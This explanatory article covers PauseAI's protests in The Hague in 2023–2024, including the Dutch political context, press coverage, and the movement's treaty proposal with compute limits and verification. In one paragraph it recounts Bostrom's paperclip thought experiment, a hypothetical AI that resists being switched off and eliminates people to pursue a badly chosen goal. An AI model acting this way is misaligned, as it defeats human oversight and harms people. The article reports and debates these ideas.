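# PauseAI protests in The Hague, 2023–2024

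## What is PauseAI, and why did it protest in The Hague?

PauseAI is an international protest and lobbying movement that wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that those systems are safe. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. On 11 August 2023 the movement protested in The Hague, where the Dutch parliament and ministries sit, and it listed the city again for its international protest day on 21 October 2023. The Dutch cabinet had resigned in July 2023, before both dates, and was not replaced until the following summer.

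### The founder and his fear

Meindertsma worked with databases before he became an activist. He co-founded Argu, an open-source platform for online political participation, and ran Ontola, a software firm that aims to give people more control over their data, according to the biographical note to Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it safely?* (2024). His worry about AI began with Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that machines much cleverer than people could escape human control. Meindertsma told van Heezik (2023), in *Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, an article in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer*, that Bostrom's lectures also influenced him. He then spent several years reading about AI safety.

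OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the subject to people outside academic philosophy, and its successor model GPT-4 came out four months later. In the press release for its first action, PauseAI (2023) emphasized how quickly AI was advancing. It said that forecasters in 2020 had expected an AI to pass university entrance exams in 2050, but GPT-4 had done it by March 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Meindertsma put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the danger. By April 2024, the podcast's note again listed him as Ontola's chief executive, though he spent most of his time on AI risk.

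In June 2023 he told Euronews he saw "a real chance" that someone would invent a superintelligent machine within a couple of months (Khatsenkova, *Could AI lead us to extinction?*). In November he told van Heezik that an AI able to end humanity might exist within a year. Both forecasts were too early, but they help explain why he chose street protest, which a handful of people can organise in days, over something slower.

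Three terms help explain the movement's case. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the spring of 2023, these were GPT-4 and its closest rivals. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. Meindertsma places it one step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI). He described AGI in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence* as AI that can do all of humanity's intellectual work. That work includes AI research, and he expects AI that can improve its successors to surpass human ability soon afterwards. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

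The best-known argument that a superintelligent AI could cause human extinction is a thought experiment that Bostrom published in 2003. In it, the AI has one instruction, to make as many paperclips as possible. People might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and human bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips. The AI would therefore do better at its task in a world without people. It would need no malice, only a badly chosen goal and enough ability to pursue it. The argument's weak points are its assumptions that an AI could gain that much power and that its makers could not have set sensible limits beforehand.

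Meindertsma's own fear is closer to his profession. He worries about an AI that can find "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the makers do not yet know about. In 2024 he estimated the price of one at around $100,000. If AI cut that to a few cents, defenders could look for flaws too, but they would need weeks to repair the systems already in use, and attackers could strike in the meantime.

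PauseAI held its first protest on 23 May 2023 outside a Microsoft office in Brussels. Meindertsma remembered seven people attending. PauseAI chose Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but it aimed its press release, in Dutch and English, at governments. It argued that no company would stop alone for fear of its competitors, and no country would either, so governments had to meet at a summit and agree on a pause. By mid-June PauseAI had nearly 300 members, according to Khatsenkova.

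### The two statements behind the movement

PauseAI took the idea of a pause from *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the halt to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Other AI development could continue.

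More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March. By 5 May the list had 27,565 names, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. TU/e's *No one knows for sure where we are now* mentions several signatories who were researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. The total deserves some caution because the text had leaked early and pranksters had added false names, as the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged on 31 March. The institute vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

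No leading laboratory stopped training in response. The letter was also criticized by researchers who were themselves critical of the laboratories. According to van Heezik, Margaret Mitchell and Emily Bender objected that it overlooked harm AI companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data on a huge scale and concentrating power in a few hands.

The second text appeared on 30 May 2023, a week after the Brussels protest. Its single sentence, given in full in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed it, as did the heads of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders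 did not. According to *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the statement is so short because the signatories did not agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. The organisers wrote in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* that they wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern.

The March letter contains a demand, but the May statement on extinction contains only a reason for worry. PauseAI combined the two. Its Brussels press release could draw only on the letter, but by late June, when PauseAI (2023) called a protest at the British government's Office for AI, it was quoting the statement, and its announcement of the October protest day used both. A person can believe in the risk and still oppose a pause. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the statement and continued to build the technology. PauseAI (2023)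 criticized the companies for this in its October announcement, arguing that anyone who signs a statement that the technology could kill everyone should at least say that they would rather not build it. PauseAI (2023) repeated the appeal when it called its supporters to Bletchley Park in November.

PauseAI also went further than the letter by calling for a pause with no fixed length, which would last until developers can show that the largest models are safe.

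Alongside the protests, Meindertsma tried a softer approach. In June 2023 he helped launch a Dutch open letter, *Politiek, neem controle over AI* ("Politicians, take control of AI"), whose signatories included the columnists Bas Heijne and Sander Schimmelpenninck. His first draft said more about existential risk, but he told van Heezik that fewer people would have signed it, so the final text focused mainly on prejudice, disinformation and threats to privacy. Even so, the digital rights groups Bits of Freedom and Waag, which already campaigned on AI, refused to sign. Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft, gave van Heezik the usual reason for such distrust, which is that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present problems and helps technology companies avoid regulation.

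### Why The Hague

Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that PauseAI protests at technology companies, at parliaments or near relevant events, where there are people around and the location fits the story. He expected the protests to get people talking about the subject through journalists and social media. In London or San Francisco, activists could stand outside a leading AI laboratory. The Netherlands had no laboratory that trained frontier AI, which left the state as the target.

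The Dutch parliament, ministries and most embassies are in The Hague, although Amsterdam is the constitutional capital. The House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the elected lower house, normally meets in the Binnenhof, a medieval complex in the old centre. The Binnenhof has been under renovation since 2021, so the House has moved to a former ministry at Bezuidenhoutseweg 67, next to the Central Station. The Ministry of Economic Affairs is next door. On the other side of the station, the Ministry of the Interior and the Ministry of Justice share a pair of towers on the Turfmarkt.

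Wijnhaven lies beside the Turfmarkt, a couple of minutes on foot from those towers and roughly a kilometre from the House. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group then working mainly on Australian policy, invited people to gather there on 11 August between four and five in the afternoon. The location suited the subject because the Interior Ministry was responsible for digital affairs. But that day was a Friday in the House's summer recess, so passers-by were far more likely to be civil servants on their way home than members of parliament.

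### Who could answer the protesters

Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digital affairs, was the politician with the most obvious reason to listen. A state secretary is a junior minister who looks after part of a ministry's work and has no full vote in the council of ministers. Van Huffelen also shared responsibility for AI with other members of the government. When the House's digital affairs committee debated AI on 25 January 2023, she appeared with Micky Adriaansens, the minister of economic affairs, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023). The Dutch cabinet's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022), an October 2022 policy letter on AI, came from six members of the government.

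Some of PauseAI's critics also thought this arrangement was too weak. In August 2023, Amnesty (2023), Bits of Freedom, Waag and two other groups wrote to the political parties drafting their election programmes. They asked for a full minister of digital affairs who could speak and take decisions in the council of ministers on any issue with a digital side.

Members of the House have two tools relevant to the protesters' demands, motions and written questions. A motion is a request or opinion on which the House votes. The government need not carry it out, but a minister who ignores one may have to defend that choice in debate. Written questions are easier to use because a single member can submit them without a majority. The government must answer publicly in writing, normally within three weeks. Committees can also submit questions, and those answers may take much longer. The digital affairs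 committee submitted questions about the government's policy on generative AI, which produces text and images, on 16 February 2024. The reply is dated 27 June, more than four months later (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2024).

By then the Netherlands had been without a regular cabinet for almost a year. Prime minister Mark Rutte's fourth cabinet fell on 7 July 2023 in a dispute over asylum, five weeks before the protest at Wijnhaven. It stayed on as a caretaker cabinet to run current business until its successor was ready. A caretaker cabinet can still answer questions and attend summits, but by custom it avoids major new policy, which a halt to frontier AI would have been. The House can also declare a subject "controversial", which puts it on hold for the next cabinet.

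Voters elected a new House on 22 November 2023, and Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom came first. After coalition talks through the winter and spring, four parties presented an agreement on 16 May 2024. The new cabinet under Dick Schoof took office on 2 July, when Van Huffelen left her post. Anyone who protested in The Hague between July 2023 and July 2024 was therefore addressing ministers who had already resigned.

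PauseAI timed its international protest days to the AI summits, intergovernmental meetings on the safety of frontier AI. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and PauseAI scheduled its October protest day for eleven days before it. Meindertsma had been asking for a summit since May, but he wanted one that would impose a moratorium. Matt Clifford, who was organising the meeting for the British prime minister, had already ruled out a moratorium and called a pause premature. The Netherlands took part in the summit, so a protest in The Hague could address the Dutch representatives at Bletchley as well as politicians at home.

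The second summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On 13 May, PauseAI supporters protested in thirteen countries (Gordon, *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, 2024). They wanted to persuade the ministers who would attend the summit (DailyAI, *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models*, 2024), although the Dutch ministers had seven weeks left in office.

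## What happened at the Hague protests, who came and who reported them?

The protest of 11 August 2023 is the only PauseAI gathering in The Hague known to have been described afterwards. No account written after 21 October 2023 confirms that people came that day, and no evidence links the city to the protest day of 13 May 2024. No turnout figure for The Hague has been found for any of the three dates, whether from the organisers, the police or a reporter.

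### 11 August 2023: speeches and flyers at Wijnhaven

The August protest was a Dutch event, not part of an international day. PauseAI lists it among its past protests as "11th of August, Netherlands", separately from the October entry. The list has ten earlier protests, six in London and the others in Brussels, San Francisco, New York and Melbourne. Two of these, at Google DeepMind in London and at OpenAI in San Francisco, began a few days before the Brussels protest that PauseAI calls its first action. The movement had therefore been protesting abroad for almost three months before it held a protest in the Netherlands, its founder's own country.

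The only known description of the afternoon comes from the Campaign for AI Safety, an allied group that had advertised the protest. In a later newsletter, it wrote that activists gave speeches, handed out flyers and talked with local residents. It also called the speeches "impactful", but this is weak evidence of their effect because the group was recruiting for PauseAI in the same newsletter. There is no particular reason to doubt its account of the activities, which are typical of a small protest scheduled to last an hour.

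The newsletter contains no attendance figure and no names. It refers readers to a press release in English and Dutch, but neither version has been found. The release may well have included the speakers' names, since PauseAI quoted Meindertsma in its press release for October. He probably came to The Hague, since he lived in Utrecht, less than an hour away by train, but no account confirms that he was there.

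It is also unclear how much the speakers demanded. PauseAI wrote on its website that the purpose of the protest was "to demand a pause on dangerous AI development". According to the Campaign for AI Safety, the activists asked the Dutch government to make reducing the risks of AI a priority. A government could do that without a pause, for example by funding safety research. PauseAI reused its sentence almost word for word for the October protest day and for a protest at OpenAI in February 2024, so it may be weak evidence of what the speakers said at Wijnhaven.

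PauseAI later gave the event little prominence. Its *About Us* lists milestones starting with Bletchley Park in November 2023 and then the OpenAI protest, but leaves out The Hague. The announcement of the August protest was still on PauseAI's website in 2026.

### 21 October 2023: announced, but not confirmed

PauseAI published two different lists of cities for its first international protest day, and The Hague is on both. Its announcement page first listed seven cities in six countries: San Francisco and Boston in the United States, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. The press release further down the page announced protests in eight countries, leaving out Boston and adding Jerusalem and Berlin. The organisers were also inviting people in other countries to set up their own protests, so the number of locations could still change.

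PauseAI gave Parliament Square as the meeting place for London, but only the city and a link to a sign-up form for The Hague. The exact spot, starting time and speakers are unknown. The protest was on a Saturday, when the ministries are closed, so the protesters would have met shoppers and tourists more often than civil servants.

PauseAI expected the day to be the largest protest ever held for an AI moratorium "by a wide margin". Afterwards, the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported that people around the world had taken part and directed readers to LinkedIn for highlights and speeches. It named no cities and gave no total. PauseAI's list of past protests has a single line for the whole day.

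A small gathering in The Hague seems likely, since Dutch supporters had held one ten weeks earlier. But an announcement is weak evidence that a protest took place, because PauseAI had also announced one at the United Nations in New York for 18 July 2023 that its website now marks as cancelled.

### 13 May 2024: no sign of a protest in The Hague

The evidence is even weaker for the second international day. An early announcement by PauseAI (2024) lists only San Francisco and Berlin, and the link for Berlin had not yet been added. Most of its text comes from the October announcement, and it gives 13 May as a Saturday, though it was a Monday. It was evidently a first draft, and other cities joined later.

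In TIME, Gordon counted protests in thirteen countries but named only six: the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. DailyAI counted fourteen cities and named New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo. The Netherlands may have been among the other seven countries in Gordon's count. But if both totals are right, almost every country had a protest in only one city, and a Dutch protest could just as well have been in Amsterdam or Utrecht as in The Hague.

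### How many people came to protests elsewhere

PauseAI's protests in other cities give some idea of how many people it could bring together. In May 2023, Volpicelli counted five members at a protest at Microsoft's Brussels office (*The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, Politico, 2023), two fewer than Meindertsma later remembered. One carried a placard reading "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". A year later Gordon, also a reporter, saw about 20 people outside the British technology ministry in London. They included an Oxford undergraduate, who gave a speech, and a freelance writer who said that ChatGPT had reduced demand for her work.

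The only turnout figure for a PauseAI protest in the Netherlands comes from Amsterdam, where PauseAI (2025) reported around 25 people on 13 December 2025. That is the organiser's own figure, and the movement was much larger by then than in its first summer. The August 2023 protest at Wijnhaven probably did not draw many more people than that, and may have drawn only a handful.

Unlike the Hague protesters, the Amsterdam protesters had found a Dutch company with power over the whole industry, ASML. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the tiny circuits on the most advanced AI chips. PauseAI wanted the Dutch government to require ASML to supply only customers who committed to a moratorium on superintelligence through binding agreements, let an independent commission check their compliance, and demanded the same of their own business customers. The last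 condition is essential because ASML sells to chip manufacturers, not AI laboratories. The obligation would have to pass from the manufacturer to the chip designer, and then to whoever trains the models.

PauseAI argued that medical research, climate modelling and other useful AI could continue under such a rule. It also pointed out that ASML already withholds exports from China and Russia for national security reasons. This is a real but limited precedent, because export controls sort customers mainly by country, which is fairly easy to check. PauseAI's rule would depend on what a customer's customer does with a chip years after ASML has delivered the machine, and the same machines also make chips for phones and laptops.

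In Britain the protests grew much faster. On 28 February 2026 PauseAI's British branch and several other groups marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. They demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done in principle. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300 in its press release, but gave a figure of around 500 elsewhere on its website. In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a sceptical columnist for The Spectator reported seeing a group of 100 at the rally before the march (Evans, 2026), though more people may have joined along the way. The gap between PauseAI's two figures is a reason to treat its count for Amsterdam as approximate too.

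PauseAI and its partner Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the harm that existing AI products do, both brought people to the London march. According to Transformer's report on the march, *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, the invitation had reached well beyond people who follow AI policy closely. Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that a PauseAI rally on 21 November 2026 drew around 1,000 people. No protest of that size has taken place in the Netherlands.

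### Extinction Rebellion and the dispute over tactics

Extinction Rebellion, the climate movement, has held far more disruptive protests in The Hague than PauseAI has. It has repeatedly blocked the Utrechtsebaan, the last stretch of the A12 motorway, which runs into the city past the temporary home of the House of Representatives. Police arrested more than 1,500 people at one blockade on 27 May 2023, four days after PauseAI's protest in Brussels. In September 2024 the group was extending its A12 protest to an overnight stay, according to DutchNews' *Extinction Rebellion expands A12 protest to an overnight stay* (2024).

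For example, in a smaller blockade on 15 August 2026, several dozen activists sat down on the road at about two in the afternoon without having notified the city. Mayor Jan van Zanen ordered the police to clear the road at once. At a quarter past three the police told the activists to leave or face arrest, then carried those who would not walk to a waiting bus. They arrested forty people and released them at the edge of the city. Hart van Nederland published a national news report, *Politie beëindigt XR-blokkade op A12, activisten weggedragen* (2026), that afternoon.

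PauseAI has generally avoided this kind of confrontation. It has a code of conduct for protesters, and it promised in an undated invitation to a protest in Amsterdam that the event would have a permit and would not block traffic. Dutch law requires organisers to notify the mayor in advance, not to get a permit, but the promise made clear that nobody who came needed to fear arrest. It is not known whether the organisers notified the city about the Wijnhaven protest, but nothing in the Campaign for AI Safety's account suggests that they obstructed anyone.

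The blockade of August 2026 drew more attention partly because it stopped traffic on a motorway, and the police and the mayor had to respond. It may not have involved many more people than PauseAI's protest in Amsterdam. A group handing out flyers beside a road requires no such response and gives a news editor little reason to send a reporter.

WIRED's report on the May 2024 protests, which, like TIME's, centred on London, described a split among PauseAI's members over tactics. Disruption appeals to a movement whose founder believed in 2023 that a fatal AI might be a year away, because lawful protest can take much longer than that to change a policy. But a blockade needs people who are willing to be arrested, and a group of five or ten can lose most of its active members that way. PauseAI was also trying to win over politicians and gain credibility from well-known scientists, which is harder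 for a group known mainly for blocking traffic.

The distinction between the two movements has since become less clear. The London march of February 2026 briefly stopped traffic on a main road. Mills reported that Extinction Rebellion itself organised an AI protest with Pull the Plug on 5 December 2026, and that hundreds of people marched through central London to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

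### Who reported the protests

Dutch journalists wrote more about PauseAI's members than about its protests. PauseAI's press page lists two articles in the newspaper NRC, from 2023 and 2024, and describes the second as an interview with three members. De Groene Amsterdammer and the regional paper Leidsch Dagblad interviewed Meindertsma. The page also lists podcasts, a talk show and a debate night. An article in the newspaper AD has no description, so it could conceivably mention a protest in The Hague. The page lists nothing from the public broadcaster NOS, the newspaper de Volkskrant or Omroep West, the regional broadcaster for The Hague.

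By contrast, nearly every item in the British part of the same page is about a protest. The Islington Tribune and the Camden New Journal covered the one at Google DeepMind, and the Islington Tribune also covered the one at Bletchley Park. These local papers cover small areas, so a protest at a famous company nearby suits them well.

PauseAI's press page lists no newspaper report about The Hague, which is some evidence that there wasn't one, since PauseAI had good reason to advertise any coverage. But the page is incomplete. It omits Gordon's article in TIME and *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* (Foot, 2023), in which the local paper Westminster Extra previewed the London gathering of 21 October. PauseAI could also have missed a short item about The Hague.

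The international press also preferred the founder's story. *SAFETY FIRST* (Meaker, 2023), a profile of Meindertsma in WIRED's September 2023 print issue, drew partly on a video call to his home in Utrecht. He told Meaker that he cried every other day and that each goodbye to his parents or friends felt as if it might be the last. A profile like this does not depend on protest turnout. NRC was similarly interested in who the protesters were. When the Amsterdam debating centre Pakhuis de Zwijger advertised a talk by Meindertsma, it said the paper had written about him and other activists the month before.

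The most telling omission is in a long article on the fear of AI that De Groene Amsterdammer published on 30 November 2023, less than six weeks after the international protest day. Van Heezik interviewed Meindertsma for the article and cited protests at OpenAI in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London to show how much the movement had grown that year, but did not mention The Hague.

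## What did the protesters demand, and could it work?

PauseAI wanted governments to ban companies from building a superintelligence, and to intervene before anyone trained one. A global halt was technically feasible in 2023 because training a frontier model took thousands of scarce chips in one place. It was much less certain that rival states would agree to a halt and keep to it, and a halt gets technically harder every year.

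### What PauseAI asked for

For its October 2023 protest day, PauseAI published demands for three groups. It asked policymakers not to let companies build a superintelligence, and to apply regulations and hardware restrictions before training starts, arguing that a new capability is very hard to contain once it exists. It asked companies to support a pause in principle, even if competition kept them from stopping alone. It asked guests at the Bletchley summit to put safety before economic growth.

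PauseAI also cited polls in which over 70% of people wanted to slow AI down and over 60% wanted rules to prevent a superintelligence. It complained that no law being drafted would do this and blamed lobbying by AI companies. The polls are some evidence of public sympathy, but people can tell a pollster they favour a pause without considering what they might have to give up.

In its draft announcement for May 2024, PauseAI repeated all three demands almost word for word. The protesters in London that day described an easier condition for lifting a pause than proving that a model is safe. According to Gordon, they said development could continue if companies first let others thoroughly test their models for safety.

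The Campaign for AI Safety reported that protesters at Wijnhaven in August 2023 asked the Dutch government to give priority to AI risks. This is the only request known from that protest, and it does not mention a law or a treaty.

### The proposal, step by step

The protest announcements linked to a longer proposal, which PauseAI revised several times. An index of its website from around early 2024 summarises the proposal as a temporary pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a ban on training with copyrighted material, and liability for model makers. The October 2024 version (PauseAI, 2024) has the same core and much more detail.

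The protesters' plan begins with a summit to produce a treaty that all members of the United Nations would sign. The treaty would set up an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval to train any model above a certain size, for example one billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, had 1.5 billion, so at that threshold the agency would have to review many harmless projects.

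A stricter rule would apply above the level of GPT-4, where developers could train a general model only if they could guarantee its safety. A model would fall under this rule if it met any one of these conditions:

- it had more than 10¹² parameters;
- its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic);
- its makers expected it to be more capable than GPT-4.

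The proposal also requires oversight during training. Narrow systems, such as those that recognise cancer in medical images, would be exempt.

A finished model would then need a second approval before release. Independent testers would look for dangerous capabilities, partly by deliberately trying to make the model do harm ("red-teaming"). PauseAI warns against relying on these tests alone. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can rarely prove that it lacks one.

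The safety guarantee is the hardest condition to meet. Nobody knows how to give one for a general AI system, and PauseAI accepts that the problem may be unsolvable. If it is, PauseAI would never allow the training, so the pause it calls temporary could be permanent.

The new agency would also need more power than the comparison with the IAEA suggests. The IAEA inspects and reports, but national regulators license the reactors. PauseAI's agency would decide what American and Chinese companies may build. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a system closer to the nuclear one. Countries would regulate their own developers, an international agency would monitor them, and a country without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The chip restriction would give countries a strong reason to join, which PauseAI's proposal lacks. But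 Belfield would let the United States and its allies train frontier models together, which PauseAI wants to stop.

### Why control has to come before training

Training a frontier model takes thousands of the most advanced chips, which only a few companies make, running in a data centre for weeks or months. The result is a file of parameters that anyone with access can copy, and running the model takes far less hardware than training it. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked the file online. After that, no regulator could have recalled every copy.

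A training run is easier to control than a file because it needs so much hardware. The Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. At that rate, a single chip would need almost 800 years to reach PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ operations, and 10,000 chips would need about a month. Those 10,000 chips cost hundreds of millions of dollars and use more than ten megawatts of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. PauseAI suggests verifying compliance by tracking chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centres and chip factories, tracing payments and rewarding whistleblowers.

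Meindertsma made the same case before the Bletchley summit, in an article with Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. They argued that a pause was enforceable because only large AI companies and data centres could train the leading models. They wanted regulators to adjust the computing limit as algorithms became more efficient.

That adjustment matters a great deal. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year, then after ten years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations by using about 10²². Roughly ten H100s could do that in a month, and inspectors could not find every group of ten chips.

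PauseAI expects that people will eventually be able to train a potential superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. It therefore suggests considering limits on publishing more efficient algorithms and on improving chips. These measures would be much more intrusive than inspecting data centres, since they would restrict ordinary computer science and the hardware that everyone uses. But a pause that lasted for decades would probably need them.

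A lower limit would provide more time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, suggests a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's, with monitoring from 10²² FLOP. MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would also require countries to move their AI chips into declared data centres and strictly limit the number kept elsewhere. However, a lower limit would forbid more useful work.

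### Are there precedents for such a treaty?

In WIRED's report on the May 2024 protests, Meindertsma cited the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the treaty banning blinding laser weapons as evidence that countries can agree on binding limits.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. It resembles PauseAI's proposal in several ways. The danger was global, a few companies made most of the product, and governments tightened the limits over time. Restrictions on trade with countries that hadn't joined also encouraged them to join, and eventually every member of the United Nations did.

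But by 1987 scientists had already measured the ozone hole over Antarctica, and chemical companies were developing substitutes, so people could keep their refrigerators. Nobody has measured the harm from a superintelligence, and there is no substitute that would give its makers the same power and profit. Cheating on CFCs is also easier to detect than a secret training run, which leaves no chemical in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that someone was producing a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

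The laser ban is a closer precedent in its timing, because countries adopted it in 1995, before blinding lasers had become common weapons. It shows that governments can act before a disaster. But it covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, and gave up little of military value. The dangerous uses of a general AI model are much harder to separate from the useful ones, because the skill that helps it repair software also helps it break into computers. The laser ban also has no inspectors, which would be a serious weakness in an AI treaty that countries had strong reasons to break.

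Nuclear arms control is a better test, because the superpowers limited weapons they valued highly. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) used past arms control agreements as models for MIRI's treaty. Satellites could count missile silos, but Scher acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. A limit on total computation avoids part of this problem, since inspectors would only need to know how much training took place.

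### Objections and replies

Matt Clifford had called a pause premature and did not expect "hard controls" from the Bletchley summit. PauseAI (2023) replied that Britain was relying on forecasts from before ChatGPT and had less time than it thought. Treaties take years, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger may act too late. But a government can't decide when to start from this argument alone. It would have supported a pause in 2015 too, which is why PauseAI relied so heavily on forecasts.

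Other critics reject the extinction argument itself, among them Theresa Züger, who researches AI and society in Berlin, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun compared the debate to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920", according to *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. On this view, engineers cannot make a machine safe before they know how it will work. Barten and Meindertsma answered this kind of argument by arguing that people usually make technology safe by trial and error, but the first uncontrolled superintelligence could be a disaster that leaves no chance to try again.

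They were less convincing about why people would lose to such a machine. They compared it to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, when you can predict that he will win without knowing what moves he will make. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a much stronger player can still lose after starting without a queen. Another replied that an AI would have its own advantages in knowledge and speed. The first reader's objection is reasonable, since people would start with control of the power stations and data centres. But the case for a pause does not require certain defeat. Meindertsma told van Heezik that the lack of scientific evidence mattered little when the possible harm was so severe.

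Roel Dobbe, the Delft computer scientist who thinks talk of extinction helps technology companies, cited Rishi Sunak as an example to van Heezik. Before the Bletchley summit, Sunak, then British prime minister, quoted the extinction statement while promising not to rush to regulate. Dobbe called this kind of policy "safety washing". The objection works well against Sunak, who offered research in place of rules, but less well against PauseAI, which wanted to ban the companies' most ambitious project. Meindertsma also denied that concern about extinction had to compete with concern about present harm.

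Like PauseAI, Dobbe doubts that developers can build safety into an AI system, since even a hammer's safety depends on how people use it. Barten and Meindertsma distrusted "alignment", the attempt to make AI act on human values, because people disagree about values and developers cannot yet make models reliably pursue the right goals. Still, a pause could have helped at least one large company, because if governments had frozen AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI would have kept the best model on the market.

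The most serious practical objection is that a pause would favour whoever ignored it. PauseAI therefore wants a global pause, but also wants individual countries, especially the United States, to begin immediately. Barten and Meindertsma thought that the United States and Britain could start at very short notice and bring in China later. That was plausible for a few months in 2023, when American companies were ahead, but they could have lost their lead during a long pause. A pause in the Netherlands alone would have achieved almost nothing, because the country had no frontier laboratory to stop.

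By February 2025, three summits had produced nothing legally binding, so PauseAI (2025) called for a process that was faster than ordinary diplomacy and that no single country could veto. It also considered the participation of the United States and China essential. These conditions are hard to combine. A treaty binds only the countries that accept it, so either power could still block an effective pause by refusing to join.

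### The GPT-4 threshold and the 2026 forecast

In the spring of 2023, "more powerful than GPT-4" meant more powerful than any existing model. Within two years, several companies had passed that level, and some had released their models for anyone to download. In the February 2025 version of its proposal, PauseAI stopped naming GPT-4 but kept nearly the same limit. It set the threshold at 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which GPT-4 had scored 86.4%.

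A rule that would have stopped the next generation of models in 2023 would have banned new versions of widely used products in 2025, and it could not have removed models that people had already downloaded. This supports PauseAI's argument for acting before training, but it also makes the original proposal out of date. A pause today would have to set a much higher threshold or force companies to return to weaker models.

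In the October 2023 press release, Meindertsma said that forecasters in 2020 had expected human-level AI in 2055, but that the average prediction was now 2026. In its announcement for Bletchley, PauseAI cited Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. PauseAI wrote that the date predicted there for the "first AGI" had moved from 2047 to 2026 in 18 months, but it did not give the definition of "first AGI".

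Metaculus had two main questions about when general AI would arrive, and 2026 best fits the easier one, about "weakly general" AI. That question required a single system to pass a fairly modest conversation test, solve language puzzles, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. The forecast for the harder question, about a more demanding kind of general AI, was several years later. If PauseAI used the easier question, "human-level AI" was an exaggeration, and PauseAI may have been comparing forecasts for two different questions when it compared 2026 with 2055.

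By late 2026, AI was far beyond the language and mathematics parts of the easier definition. It still could not do all human intellectual work, so 2026 was too early for human-level AI in Meindertsma's sense. But PauseAI was right that the British government had less time than many people assumed. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in November 2026 that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development.

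### Where the treaty demand stands now

Barten has since promoted a compromise. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposed that countries agree in advance to pause if government AI safety institutes find the risks unacceptable. Sceptics could sign such a treaty more easily, since they expect the pause would never begin. The paper itself, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), cites PauseAI's proposal among earlier ideas.

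The AI Security Institute's leaders warned in the same letter that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was "already under way". A treaty triggered by an institute's warning could therefore come too late, which is an argument for PauseAI's approach.

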